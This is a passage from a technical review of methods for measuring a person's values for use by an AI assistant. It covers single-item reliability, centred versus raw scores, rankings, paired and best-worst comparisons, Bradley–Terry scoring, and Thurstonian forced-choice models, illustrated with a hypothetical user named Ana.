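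Alpha also misses errors that affect all the items at once. *Deflecting the Value Compass* reports an experiment in which 200 American adults did three tasks, each time writing advice about another person's dilemma and then filling in a parallel form of the PVQ. In the second task, some first discussed the dilemma with a chatbot for up to ten minutes, while the others read a fixed text. The conversations shifted priorities towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points compared with the text, and most of the shift had gone by the next task. If Ana answered all her portraits just after discussing her career with an assistant, her answers could be consistent and still misstate her usual priorities. Spreading the portraits over several days would reduce this risk.

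### How well one item can replace several

The Short Schwartz Value Survey has one item for each of the ten earlier values. People see each value with a few descriptors and rate it on a nine-point scale. The scale's end labels, as quoted in *Feeling hopeful*, match those of the full survey. This method is very similar to Ana's direct ratings. The short survey's developers compared it with the full survey and the PVQ in a study of 670 people, and tested its stability over time with 112.

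*Parental Values and Children's Resilience*, which used a Romanian version with parents, cites satisfactory retest reliability and a congruence coefficient of about 0.96 between the short and full surveys. A congruence coefficient compares patterns, here most likely the positions of the values around the circle, so even a high coefficient doesn't show how closely one person's short score matches her full score.

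Random error alone limits that match. The highest expected correlation between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If one item has a reliability of 0.50 and a full scale has 0.75, the limit is about 0.61, even when both measure the same thing. *Parental Values and Children’s Resilience* deals with the weakness of single items partly by also analysing broader groups of values. An assistant could likewise average Ana's direct ratings for security, conformity and tradition to see how much she favours conservation overall.

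The Twenty Item Values Inventory and its ten-item companion are short versions of the 40-item PVQ. Their developers built them using answers from 38,049 people. They then evaluated them on answers from another 29,143 and found that the short versions reproduced the correlations between values and other variables well, which is what a researcher studying groups needs.

Agreement between a short and a long version is harder to interpret. If both scores come from a single sitting, the same answers count towards both. With four items per value and an alpha of 0.64, the average for the 40-item PVQ, a score from two of the items would correlate about 0.86 with the score from all four. A separate two-item test of the same quality would be expected to correlate only about 0.55 with the four-item score.

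Vecchione and Davidov (2026), in *Can the PVQ21 Measure Schwartz's Refined Values?*, avoided this overlap by giving 645 Italian adults both the 21-item and the 57-item questionnaire. They conclude that single items from the shorter one can capture most of the 19 refined values. This helps survey researchers who have only the 21 items, but a single item can represent a value well across a sample and still be too noisy to show which of two similarly important values Ana ranks higher.

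### The dispute over analysing centred scores

Researchers disagree about whether to use centred scores when studying how values relate to traits or behaviour, such as optimism or voting, across many people. The instructions for *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* allow researchers either to centre the scores or to keep the raw scores and add each person's average as a control variable. Schwartz and Cieciuch centred the scores to map the values around the circle, but used raw scores for all their other analyses.

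The objection to centred scores is that they always add up to zero. Anyone who knows four of Ana's five centred ratings can work out the fifth, so a regression that includes all five has no unique solution. Researchers can leave one value out, but each remaining coefficient then measures an effect relative to the omitted value, and may change sign if they omit a different one.

Correlations have a similar problem. Suppose people who give higher ratings overall tend to be more optimistic, so all the raw scores correlate positively with optimism. After centring, the values' relationships with optimism must balance out around zero, so unless they all vanish, some values will correlate negatively with optimism, although none did before. Centring also lowers the correlations between values, to an average of −0.11 for ten values with equal spread, so part of the conflict between values in centred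 data comes from the method.

Raw scores mix priorities with rating habits, and the choice between raw and centred scores can change how researchers describe people. Borg and colleagues discuss the German sociologist Helmut Klages, who used raw scores and treated groups of values as separate dimensions. He identified "active realists", who rate both duty and self-actualisation highly and are often the most common type in his data. In Schwartz's approach, the same people would have a flat profile with no clear priorities.

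Much of the dispute disappears if researchers keep the person's average in the analysis. A regression with the raw score and the average can be rewritten as one with the centred score and the average:

*b* × raw score + *c* × average = *b* × (raw score − average) + (*b* + *c*) × average

The coefficient *b* for the value is the same on both sides. A regression with the centred score alone leaves out the last term, which amounts to assuming that a person's general level makes no difference to the outcome. A developer who wants to predict users' choices from their profiles can test that assumption by including the average. If the average improves the predictions, it is worth storing, whether it reflects people's values or their rating habits.

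## Asking people to compare values: rankings, pairs and best-worst choices

Ana scored higher on self-direction than on security in both her direct ratings and her portrait answers, but random error could have produced either difference. In a comparison task, she chooses directly which of the two matters more to her.

### Rankings, pairs and small sets

In a ranking task, Ana puts a whole list of values in order of importance. This is easy with five values but gets harder as the list grows, because she has to compare each value with all those she hasn't yet ranked. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, which compares rankings and ratings in an American survey, cites an estimate that ranking takes three times as long as rating.

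A partial ranking takes less effort. The sociologist Melvin Kohn showed parents 13 qualities of children, such as honesty and good manners, and asked them to pick the three most desirable and then the best of those three. The parents also picked the three least important and then the least important of those. These four questions sort the qualities into five levels, with seven tied in the middle. With Schwartz's 19 values, 13 would be tied in the middle, so an assistant would learn which values matter most and least to Ana but little about the rest.

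The order of the list can influence a ranking. Krosnick and Alwin, in *An evaluation of a cognitive theory of response-order effects in survey measurement*, tested a variant of Kohn's question in the 1984 American General Social Survey. People, especially those with low "cognitive sophistication", favoured the qualities near the top of the list. An assistant should therefore shuffle the values before asking Ana to rank them.

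In a paired comparison, Ana sees two values and picks the more important one. Each question is simple, but *n* values make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 values make 45 pairs and 19 make 171. At five seconds per pair, answering all 171 just once would take Ana about 14 minutes.

Best-worst choices reduce the number of questions. Ana sees a small set of values and picks the most and the least important. In a set of four, these two answers settle five of the six pairs, because the most important value ranks above the other three and the two middle values rank above the least important. Only the order of the middle two stays unknown. In general, the two answers settle 2*k* − 3 pairs in a set of *k* values.

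Researchers choose the sets so that all pairs of values appear together equally often. The table shows the cost for designs in which every pair appears together exactly once, using sets of three or four for 10 values and sets of three to five for 19:

| | 10 values | 19 values |
|---|---|---|
| Answers needed to compare every pair separately | 45 | 171 |
| Best-worst sets | 12 | 21 |
| Answers needed for these sets | 24 | 42 |
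| Pairs that these answers settle directly | 42 of 45 | 127 of 171 |

An assistant can often infer how a person would order two values they haven't compared directly. If Ana ranks caring above security in one set and security above tradition in another, she probably also ranks caring above tradition.

### From choices to scores

The simplest way to score comparisons is to count wins. For best-worst choices, Lee, Soutar and Louviere's *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz’s Values* takes the number of times a person picks a value as most important, subtracts the number of times they pick it as least important, and divides by the number of times it appeared. Scores run from −1 to +1. If Ana sees security six times and picks it twice as most important and once as least important, its score is (2 − 1)/6, or about 0.17.

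Counting is fair when each value faces the others equally often. If the assistant mostly compares security with tradition, security will win many comparisons only because Ana cares little about tradition. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by estimating all the scores together. It gives each value a score *s* and assumes that

probability of choosing A over B = exp(*s*<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(*s*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*s*<sub>B</sub>))

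The difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that Ana chooses the first value over the second. If the scores are equal, she has a 50% probability of choosing either value. Adding the same number to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the scores measure how much more Ana cares about one value than another, but not how much she cares about the values overall.

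Suppose Ana rated caring higher than security, but when she compares the two four times, in different wordings, she puts security first three times. The odds are 3 to 1, so the estimated difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. This is weak evidence, because someone with no preference who answered at random would put security first at least three times in 31% of cases.

If Ana puts security ahead of caring all four times, the model has no finite estimate of the difference between them. A difference of 2 would give these four answers a probability of 0.60, a difference of 4 would give them 0.93, and a larger difference always fits better. Asking again helps only if she sometimes picks caring. The same problem affects her whole profile if she answers all 45 pairs once and never contradicts herself. The model then recovers the order of her values but not the distances between them, because it estimates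 distances from how often people go against their usual choice.

The usual solution is a prior, an assumption about how large the scores are likely to be. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues prove in *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) that a normally distributed prior guarantees a single finite estimate in a broad family of such models. If each score has a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, choosing one value over another four times out of four gives an estimated difference of 1.48. Choosing it three times out of four gives 0.68, compared with 1.10 without the prior. With so few answers, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, so a developer should base the prior on the gaps found among comparable people.

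Even with many answers, a large difference can reflect either a strong priority or consistent answering. If Ana is tired, her choices become more random and all the differences shrink, even though her priorities haven't changed. Like ratings, the differences are not trade-off weights.

The same kind of scores can describe rankings. *Two of a kind* (Moors, Vriens and colleagues, 2016) treats a ranking as a series of choices, first from the whole list and then from whatever remains. The probability of each choice is the exponential of the chosen value's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of the scores of all the values still available. If caring scores 1, security 0.5 and tradition −1, the probability that Ana ranks caring first is 0.57. The probability that she then picks security over tradition is 0.82, so the probability of the full order is 0.47. For choices of the least important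 value, the model reverses the signs of the scores. An assistant could therefore estimate one profile from rankings, pairs and best-worst choices, as long as Ana applies the same priorities in all three tasks.

The assistant could also let Ana say whether one value is slightly or much more important than another. *When Less Is More* (2025) argues that reducing such graded answers to either-or choices can recover the true ranking significantly better. In simulations by Fageot and colleagues, graded answers gave similar accuracy with far fewer questions, though the researchers warn that these answers may be more sensitive to noise. Either-or questions are probably safer for a single user, because it's unclear how much that user means by "much more".

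### Choices that form a circle

Suppose Ana puts security above achievement, achievement above self-direction, and self-direction above security. No ranking fits all three answers, which researchers describe as intransitive.

A user who picks A over B, B over C and C over A may care about the three values almost equally. Two of the eight possible combinations of answers form a circle like this, so someone choosing at random would produce one 25% of the time. Ten values contain 120 groups of three, so random clicking would create about 30 circles. A few circles among closely ranked values are therefore normal, but a number near 30 suggests that the user isn't reading the questions.

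Alternatively, each pair may have made her think of a different situation. She may have thought of her rent when comparing security with achievement, and of moving out of her parents' house when comparing self-direction with security. In that case her answers are all sincere, and the assistant would learn more by asking what she had in mind than by looking for a mistake.

Repeating the three questions on another day helps distinguish these explanations. If Ana has no preference and chooses at random, the same circle will appear again only one time in eight. If it appears again, she probably has different reasons for each choice.

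The Bradley–Terry model can't represent a stable circle. It would give the three values equal scores, just as it would for someone who had no preference among them. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, discuss models that can represent circles by estimating a separate probability for every pair, but consider this unrealistic when there are few answers. Ten values would require 45 probabilities. It is simpler to store Ana's individual choices along with her scores. A ranking task wouldn't reveal the circle, because it forces her to put the three values in some order.

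### Whether rankings are better than ratings

Researchers have compared rankings and ratings of values since the 1970s and still disagree about which is better, partly because they test different things. Some look at the average order of values in a group, some at the structure of the answers, and others at how well the answers predict something else.

Ranking and rating agree most closely on the average order of values. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) used an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey. Some respondents ranked Kohn's 13 qualities of children, and others rated each quality on a five-point scale. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, which appears to be an earlier version of the article, analyses the answers of 973 parents. The order of the qualities by average ranking correlated 0.966 with their order by average rating, and both orders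 put honesty first and "acting like a child should" last.

In earlier studies of Rokeach's values, including one by Rankin and Grube (1980), the orders produced by each person's rankings and ratings agreed much less, mainly because ratings allow ties. Jungemann (2011), in *Comparison of a Ranking and Rating Format of the 5Plus5*, found a similar problem with a personality test. When 111 students completed both the ranking and rating versions, their scores on the same traits correlated only 0.295 to 0.555.

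Rankings and ratings also produce different correlations between qualities. In the 1980 survey's rankings, self-direction and conformity were opposite ends of one dimension, so parents who ranked obedience high tended to rank curiosity low. In the ratings, they were two dimensions with a positive correlation of 0.68. Both results partly reflect the method, because moving one quality up a ranking pushes others down, and people who habitually give high ratings give them to every quality.

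*A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1988) examined the effect of this habit in data from 466 adults in the same survey. After Krosnick and Alwin removed the people who rated all the qualities about equally, ratings gave similar results to rankings. They suggest that ranking may therefore be the better method, but the finding also supports using ratings for people who distinguish between values. Since an assistant can't exclude users who rate everything the same, it can ask them to compare the values instead.

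The evidence on prediction is mixed. In the 1980 survey, parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44% of the variation in the contrast between self-direction and conformity when parents ranked the qualities, but only 27% when they rated them. This favours rankings, although the statistical model of the rankings fitted the data poorly. Both figures measure how well parents' backgrounds predict their values, whereas an assistant needs to know how well a person's values predict their choices.

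Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, reached the opposite conclusion. The same people ranked and rated 42 values, and the ratings had better predictive validity. But 42 values make 861 pairs, and few people can have clear views on all of them, so many of the middle ranks were probably arbitrary. The advantage of ratings may be smaller with a list of ten. *The Measurement of Values for Children* reports, without giving figures, that Rankin and Grube also found that ratings predicted somewhat better, while rankings were slightly more stable over time.

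In the largest of these comparisons, Moors and colleagues asked 5,492 members of a Dutch internet panel about 17 aspects of a job, twice, at least two months apart. They randomly assigned people to rank the aspects both times, rate them both times, or switch methods. For the ranking, people chose the three most important aspects and the least important one. The researchers then used latent class analysis to group people with similar patterns of answers.

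Both methods identified an "intrinsic" group, whose members prioritise interesting and responsible work, and an "extrinsic" group, whose members prioritise pay, security and good hours. The table shows how many people in each group were in the same group the second time, calculated from the published estimates:

| First and second task | Intrinsic both times | Extrinsic both times |
|---|---|---|
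| Ranking, then ranking | 79% | 90% |
| Rating, then rating | 62% | 80% |
| Rating, then ranking | 71% | 71% |
| Ranking, then rating | 48% | 63% |

The figures for ratings are lower partly because the ratings produced four groups and the rankings three. In each sample that switched methods, less than 4% of people moved between the two opposed groups. The estimates also correct for possible errors in assigning people to groups, so individuals' raw answers would agree less often.

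The choice of method still affected some items. In the first round, the extrinsic group ranked good pay first, but it came fifth in the ratings. Moors and colleagues speculate that people readily name pay among their three priorities but hesitate to rate it above everything else. A comparison might similarly show that Ana cares more about achievement than she admits in a rating.

About 13% of those who rated first gave all 17 aspects similar ratings. When some of these people later had to rank the aspects, they fell into the three ranking groups in almost the same proportions as everyone else. They may have had ordinary priorities that their ratings didn't show, though group proportions can't prove this for any one person.

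Rankings and ratings of one person's values will probably agree mostly on the extremes. Moors and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the two methods distinguished the most and least important items equally well but differed on items of moderate importance. Ana's low score for tradition is therefore unlikely to depend much on the method, but the order of self-direction and security might.

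### Direct comparisons of Schwartz's values

Researchers had tested Schwartz's theory with separate ratings, which they then centred. Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues (2015), in *On the relative importance of personal values*, point out that nobody had checked whether centred scores match explicit comparisons. They gave people in Germany, Brazil, Spain and Israel both the PVQ and a computerised paired comparison of the values. When they mapped the values with related ones close together, both methods supported Schwartz's circular structure. This makes it less likely that the circle is a product of centring, though an individual's two profiles could still differ.

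Lee and colleagues tested best-worst choices with an online panel in Western Australia. They randomly assigned 404 people to the best-worst task and 202 to the Schwartz Value Survey. The best-worst task showed each of the ten values as a group of three terms, such as "successful, capable, ambitious". They describe 11 sets of six values, which makes 66 places, with each value appearing six times. Ten values would fill only 60 places, so some sets must have had fewer than six values or the list must have had more than ten.

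People who did the best-worst task finished the whole questionnaire 12 minutes sooner on average. Benevolence came first and power last with both methods, but four values tied at 4.36 in the ratings. The best-worst scores split these four into three levels, with self-direction at 0.18, universalism and conformity at 0.13, and security at 0.06. The best-worst answers also matched the predicted order around Schwartz's circle more closely, with a correlation of 0.99 compared with 0.73 for the raw ratings.

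In Lee and colleagues' study, the best-worst task separated the values' average scores only slightly better than ratings did. The highest and lowest averages were about 2.3 standard deviations apart for best-worst scores and 2.0 for ratings, based on the typical variation between people. Lee and colleagues emphasise that the best-worst averages covered almost half of their scale and the average ratings only a third of theirs, but the two scales aren't comparable in this way.

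The researchers also asked people how often they did 20 things, two for each value. A good measure should correlate mainly with behaviours that express the same value or a neighbouring one. The raw ratings had 55 statistically significant correlations with behaviours outside that group, the best-worst scores had 8, and the ratings corrected for each person's average had 7. By this test, best-worst choices are much better than raw ratings but no better than corrected ones. The best-worst count may be slightly high because that sample was twice as large, which makes small correlations easier to detect.

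Best-worst choices still have practical advantages. They take less time than the full survey, and translators need equivalents only for "most important" and "least important" instead of a series of labels. But grouping several terms brings back an earlier problem. The set for security includes both "national security" and "clean", so Ana could choose it for reasons that have little to do with the risk of losing her income.

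### Asking fewer questions

An assistant can choose each question based on earlier answers. If Ana always answered consistently, it could build her ranking by inserting one value at a time. It would compare each new value with the middle of the existing list, then with the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until it found the value's place. Ten values would need at most 25 comparisons, instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair, and 19 would need at most 64 instead of 171. But one accidental answer can put a value in the wrong half of the list, and this method has no later check to correct it.

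A statistical model can instead choose the next question based on how uncertain the scores are. After Ana has put caring above security, security above achievement, and achievement above tradition, the model also raises its estimate of caring relative to tradition, although she has never compared them. Goldberger and Rudi use such inferences to find the best few items in a large pool, such as job applicants, with a limited number of evaluations. Their method uses mostly thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings at first, then shifts towards comparisons between the leading candidates.

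An assistant could find Ana's three most important values in the same way. The most useful questions are about values near the boundary between third and fourth place, while comparing the two she cares about least would not help. A rule that looks only one answer ahead might skip some useful questions, because no single answer would change the top three even though two together could. Goldberger and Rudi therefore favour questions that reduce uncertainty near the boundary and switch to the one-answer-ahead rule only at the end. In their simulations, this beat the few existing methods available for comparison.

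They also warn that a system combining ratings and comparisons will ask for too many ratings if it rewards any reduction in uncertainty. Ratings, unlike comparisons, provide information about the average level of all items, but learning that Ana rates everything highly doesn't help to put her values in order.

Fageot and colleagues combine ratings and comparisons in one model by treating a rating as a comparison with an invisible threshold. In a version with only two answers, "important" and "not important", the probability of answering "important" would be:

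exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + exp(*t*))

Here *s* is the score of the value and *t* is the threshold, which the model estimates from the answers. Someone who calls everything important has a low threshold, so her ratings barely distinguish between her values, and most of the information about their order comes from the comparisons.

Combining ratings with comparisons doesn't always help. In simulations with 100 items, where the pairs were random and a comparison used as much of the budget as a rating, comparisons alone did slightly better than a mixture. A mixture did better when the top items mattered most and the system used the ratings to select promising pairs. In one such simulation, a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating. Using only one kind of question gave a weighted correlation of about 0.6 with the true scores, and the mixture raised it to over 0.9. How the budget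 was divided made little difference, as long as each kind of question received at least 10%.

That simulation had a budget of 100,000 units, or 1,000 for each item, which is more than any user would spend on a value profile. Smaller budgets produced smaller gains. The simulation also allowed many independent ratings of the same item, which Fageot and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for one person. The general strategy is still reasonable, since ratings are quick but coarse. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, show mathematically that ratings from many users can establish a rough order fairly efficiently, but that making it more exact requires far more ratings.

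Ana has already given her ratings, so the assistant can save its comparisons for the values that affect her decision. The PVQ has three portraits for self-direction in action and three for personal security, so the assistant could show her nine different pairs and ask each time which person is more like her. If she chose self-direction seven times, the estimated difference would be ln(7/2), or about 1.25. Someone with no preference would choose it at least seven times about 9% of the time. This calculation treats the nine pairs as equivalent, although one portrait may sound more appealing than the others.

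## Scoring forced-choice questionnaires

The nine pairs of portraits covered only two of Ana's values. A forced-choice questionnaire covers a whole list of values by presenting statements in small blocks, each statement expressing a different value. For example, Ana might read about a woman who helps the people close to her, one who avoids danger and one who keeps up her family's customs, and then rank the three by how much each is like her. Over many blocks, every value comes up several times in different words. The assistant then has to turn the ranks into scores, and the simplest method loses all information about how much Ana cares about the values overall.

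### Why everyone gets the same total

In the usual scoring of a block of three statements, the one ranked first earns two points for its value, the second earns one and the last earns none. Every block therefore adds three points to the total, and 20 blocks add 60, however Ana answers. Psychologists call scores with a constant total ipsative, from the Latin for "self", because they compare a person's values only with each other. A normative score shows where someone stands relative to other people. Centred ratings also have a constant total, which is zero.

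Ben rated every value 0.20 lower than Ana did. If his ratings are accurate, he would rank the portraits as she does and get identical scores, although he cares less about all of the values. Comparing ipsative scores between people can therefore be misleading. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) cites the example of a group of scientists who score low on aesthetic values. They may care about beauty as much as anyone, but their high scores on theoretical values leave fewer points for aesthetic ones.

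A constant total also forces the scores to correlate negatively on average. Suppose a questionnaire has *k* scales, each with variance *σ*², and the average correlation between them is *r*. The variance of the total is the sum of the *k* variances and the *k*(*k* − 1) covariances. Since the total is the same for everyone, its variance is zero:

*kσ*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*rσ*² = 0, so *r* = −1/(*k* − 1)

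This holds whatever the true relationships between the values are. The distortion shrinks as the number of scales grows, but it is a mistake to conclude that a long list solves the problem. Suppose simple scoring did no damage except to remove each person's average. The correlation between people's true levels on a value and their scores would then be √((1 − *c*)(1 − 1/*k*)), where *c* is the true correlation between any two values. The table shows the results for *c* = 0 and *c* = 0.30:

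| Number of scales | Forced average correlation | Score with true level, values unrelated | Score with true level, values correlate 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 7 | −0.17 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 19 | −0.06 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

With 19 unrelated values, few people score high or low on all of them, so removing each person's average changes little. But if people who care about one value tend to care about the others too, removing the average loses a lot of information, however many values are on the list.

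As with centred ratings, the scores' covariances with any outside measure add up to zero, which can produce spurious negative relationships.

Cronbach's alpha doesn't suit these scores either. Ana may rank a security portrait first when it competes with tradition and last when it competes with caring and self-direction. Her answers are consistent, but alpha counts the two security results as inconsistent. Researchers disagree about whether this makes alpha too low or too high.

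### A model of how people choose

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares argue that the fault lies in the scoring, because it treats a rank within a block as if it were a rating. Their alternative, the Thurstonian item response model, starts from an idea that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Each statement has a certain appeal for a person, and she chooses the one that appeals to her more. In the notation of *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, the appeal of statement *i*, which expresses value *a*, is

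*t*<sub>i</sub> = *μ*<sub>i</sub> + *λ*<sub>i</sub>*η*<sub>a</sub> + *ε*<sub>i</sub>

The probability that she chooses statement *i* over statement *k*, which expresses value *b*, is then

Φ( (−*γ* + *λ*<sub>i</sub>*η*<sub>a</sub> − *λ*<sub>k</sub>*η*<sub>b</sub>) / √(*ψ*<sub>i</sub>² + *ψ*<sub>k</sub>²) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *η* | The person's level on a value, usually in standard deviations from the average person |
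| *μ* | The average appeal of a statement across people |
| *λ* | The loading: how much a statement's appeal rises with the person's level on its value |
| *ε* | Everything else that makes the statement appeal to this person |
| *ψ*² | The uniqueness: the variance of *ε* |
| *γ* | The threshold: the average appeal of statement *k* minus that of statement *i* |
| Φ | The cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability |

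The model breaks each ranking or best-worst choice into such comparisons. It estimates thresholds, loadings and uniquenesses from a large sample and then finds the levels that best explain each person's choices. Unlike a simple count of wins, it can adjust for a statement that almost everyone finds attractive.

### How reversed statements reveal overall level

Suppose one statement favours self-direction and the other favours security. Both have a loading of 1 and a uniqueness of 0.5, and the threshold is 0. The denominator is then √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so the probability of choosing self-direction is Φ(*η*<sub>self-direction</sub> − *η*<sub>security</sub>). If Ben's levels are 1.0 and 0.5, he chooses self-direction with a probability of Φ(0.5) = 0.69. If Ana's levels are 2.0 and 1.5, her probability is also 0.69, so no number of such questions would show that she cares more than Ben about both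 values.

The result changes if the second statement is reverse-keyed, which means that people who care about the value find it less appealing. An example would be a portrait of someone who finds a safe life dull. Its loading is −1, so the two levels add up instead of cancelling. The table also includes two other ways to make the level visible:

| Second statement | Ben (1.0 and 0.5) | Ana (2.0 and 1.5) |
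|---|---|---|
| Favours security, loading 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Opposes security, loading −1 | 0.93 | Over 0.99 |
| Unrelated to any value, loading 0 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Favours security, but the loadings are 1.2 and 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Pairs of statements keyed in the same direction measure the difference between a person's levels on two values, and pairs keyed in opposite directions measure the sum. Together they determine each level. If Ben's levels differ by 0.5 and add up to 1.5, they are 1.0 and 0.5. Researchers call this identifying the scale origin, the fixed point from which everyone's levels are measured.

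Reversed statements are difficult to use for values because almost all value statements are worded positively and people approve of most of what they describe. Few would say that a woman who dismisses safety is like them. In the example, Ben would have a 0.50 probability of choosing self-direction over the reversed statement in every one of ten such pairs, and if he did, his answers would look the same as Ana's. A practical objection is that participants sometimes find blocks with mixed wording hard to answer, as in a study cited by Frick, Brown and Wetzel in *Investigating the Normativity of Trait Estimates From Multidimensional Forced-Choice Data*.

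Unrelated statements avoid some of these problems, but they have to appeal to people without relating to any value on the list. Relying on different loadings requires no unusual statements, but the loadings have to differ a lot. Frick and colleagues simulated two people with the same gaps between their traits but different overall levels, using positively worded statements with loadings between 0.65 and 0.95. Across 60 pairs of statements, the two people's choice probabilities always differed by less than 0.10.

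### How well the model recovers people's levels

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares tested the model on a workplace questionnaire with 16 scales, such as "competitive" and "conscientious", and 128 positively worded statements in 32 blocks of four. The 610 participants rated every statement on a five-point scale and also picked the statements that fit them most and least in each block, so the researchers could compare both formats in the same people. They also tested how well the scores predicted performance in a second sample of 219 call-centre workers, using the workers' bonuses as the measure.

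| | Ratings | Forced choice, simple scoring | Forced choice, Thurstonian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of people's average scores, in standard deviations | −1.56 to 1.44 | −0.13 to 0.12 | −1.22 to 1.03 |
| Average correlation between scales | 0.22 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Median reliability | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Average correlation with the bonus | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

With simple scoring, workers who described themselves as flexible seemed to earn smaller bonuses (a correlation of −0.21). The correlation was −0.05 with the model and 0.09 with the ratings. An employer who relied on simple scoring might have avoided flexible applicants because of an effect that the scoring method had largely created.

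The model also brought people's whole profiles closer to their rating profiles. It did much less to improve agreement with ratings on who scores higher on a particular scale, raising the median correlation only from 0.68 to 0.70. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares nevertheless conclude that the problem of ipsative data "has been effectively solved".

The simulations by Frick and colleagues suggest that this is too optimistic for questionnaires without reversed statements. The researchers generated answers from people whose true levels they knew, varying the number of traits, the size of the blocks and the share of comparisons between oppositely keyed statements. They also gave the model the correct loadings and thresholds, so any remaining errors couldn't come from estimating those badly. The table shows the average error in standard deviations of a single trait:

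| What the model estimates | All statements positively worded | Some statements reversed |
|---|---|---|
| One trait | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Sums of traits | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Difference between two traits | About 0.4 | About 0.4 |

Positively worded statements make it much harder to estimate overall level but barely affect estimates of differences. When the traits also correlated positively, the error for one trait rose to 0.47.

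Forced choice was less precise than rating, even with the Thurstonian model. Across all the simulated designs, the average error was 0.17 for five-point ratings, 0.26 for true-or-false answers, 0.32 for forced choice with the model and 0.39 for forced choice with simple scoring. Frick and colleagues attribute this to forced-choice answers containing less information. Rating three statements on a five-point scale provides 12 yes-or-no distinctions, because each rating shows whether the person is above or below four boundaries, while ranking them provides only three. But the simulated people had no rating habits and no wish to look good, so ratings from real people would have less of an advantage.

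In a second study, Frick and colleagues gave 999 adults a 60-statement personality test twice, at least two weeks apart, once as forced choice in blocks of three and once as true-or-false questions. The two formats predicted facts about people's lives, such as their number of Facebook friends and body mass index, about equally well. The researchers had expected forced choice to predict better because it makes people weigh statements against each other. The study compared forced choice only with true-or-false answers, so it doesn't show that forced choice predicts as well as a rating scale, though most of the earlier studies the researchers cite found that it does.

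The forced-choice scores correlated more weakly with other questionnaires than the true-or-false scores did. For example, agreeableness correlated −0.08 with depression in the forced-choice version and −0.41 in the true-or-false version. Part of this gap may arise because people bring the same answering habits to true-or-false questions as to the rating scales in the other questionnaires.

### Two forced-choice questionnaires for values

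*The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* (Merk, Schlotz and Falter, 2017) applied the Thurstonian model to values at work. The questionnaire uses seven groups of values from a theory by the psychologist Clare Graves. People rank seven statements in each of 20 blocks, and they took 29 minutes on average to complete all the blocks. Half the blocks begin with a phrase such as "I love" and half with one such as "I hate".

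Among 1,217 German professionals and students, the scales had reliabilities between 0.74 and 0.84. When 72 students repeated the questionnaire about 15 weeks later, the correlations between their two sets of scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90. The scores also fitted people's jobs. Staff in research and development scored highest on "understanding", which includes developing theories, while sales staff scored highest on "achieving".

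Merk and colleagues conclude that the model largely frees the scores from the limits of ipsative data and allows comparisons between people. People's average scores varied more with the model (a standard deviation of 0.26 instead of 0.03). But the "I hate" blocks don't help establish these averages, because they reverse all seven statements at once. With two loadings of −1, Ben and Ana would again have the same choice probability, this time 0.31.

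The reliabilities don't settle the question either. Merk and colleagues calculated them as squared correlations between true and estimated scores in simulated data. Seven unrelated scales could reach a reliability of 0.93² = 0.86 with no information about overall level (see the first table).

The model usually made little difference to the order of a person's scores. The median rank correlation between a person's scores from simple scoring and from the model was 0.96. For a few people the order changed considerably, with correlations as low as 0.29.

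Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Lognormal Ipsative Model for Multidimensional Compositional Items*, took the opposite approach and kept the fixed total. They asked people to divide 100 points among four statements, one for each of the four broad parts of Schwartz's circle. If Ana gives 40 points to a statement about openness to change and 20 to one about conservation, the model uses the logarithm of the ratio, ln(40/20) = 0.69. It explains this number by her priorities and the appeal of the two statements:

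ln(40/20) = (*θ*<sub>openness</sub> + *δ*<sub>1</sub>) − (*θ*<sub>conservation</sub> + *δ*<sub>2</sub>) + error

Here *θ* is the priority she gives to a group of values and *δ* is the appeal of a statement. Her four priorities must add up to zero. All loadings equal 1, so the model works with positively worded statements. The researchers also used standard software to try to fit a Thurstonian model for point allocations to the same answers, but the software warned that the model might not be identified.

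The data came from 512 people, nearly all aged 16 to 25. Students at a Hong Kong university recruited them, mostly from among their own friends. The reliabilities exceeded 0.85, perhaps partly because each of the 32 statements appeared in five of the 40 questions.

The scores can show whether Ana favours openness over conservation by more than Ben does, but not whether she cares more about openness than he does. The first comparison works because each person's overall level cancels out when one of their scores is subtracted from the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues recommend an ipsative model for preferences within a person and a Thurstonian model for comparing people on a single trait.

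### Resistance to faking

Forced choice removes some distortions completely. If Ana tends to agree with everything, that tendency raises the appeal of both statements equally, so it doesn't change her choice. Her wish to look good cancels out only if both statements are equally admirable, so test developers ask raters how desirable each statement is and pair statements with similar ratings.

Frick and colleagues cite several studies in which forced choice reduced faking, including some where the blocks contained reversed statements. These studies concern personality tests, often for job applicants. Merk and colleagues expected their values questionnaire to be hard to distort but didn't test this.

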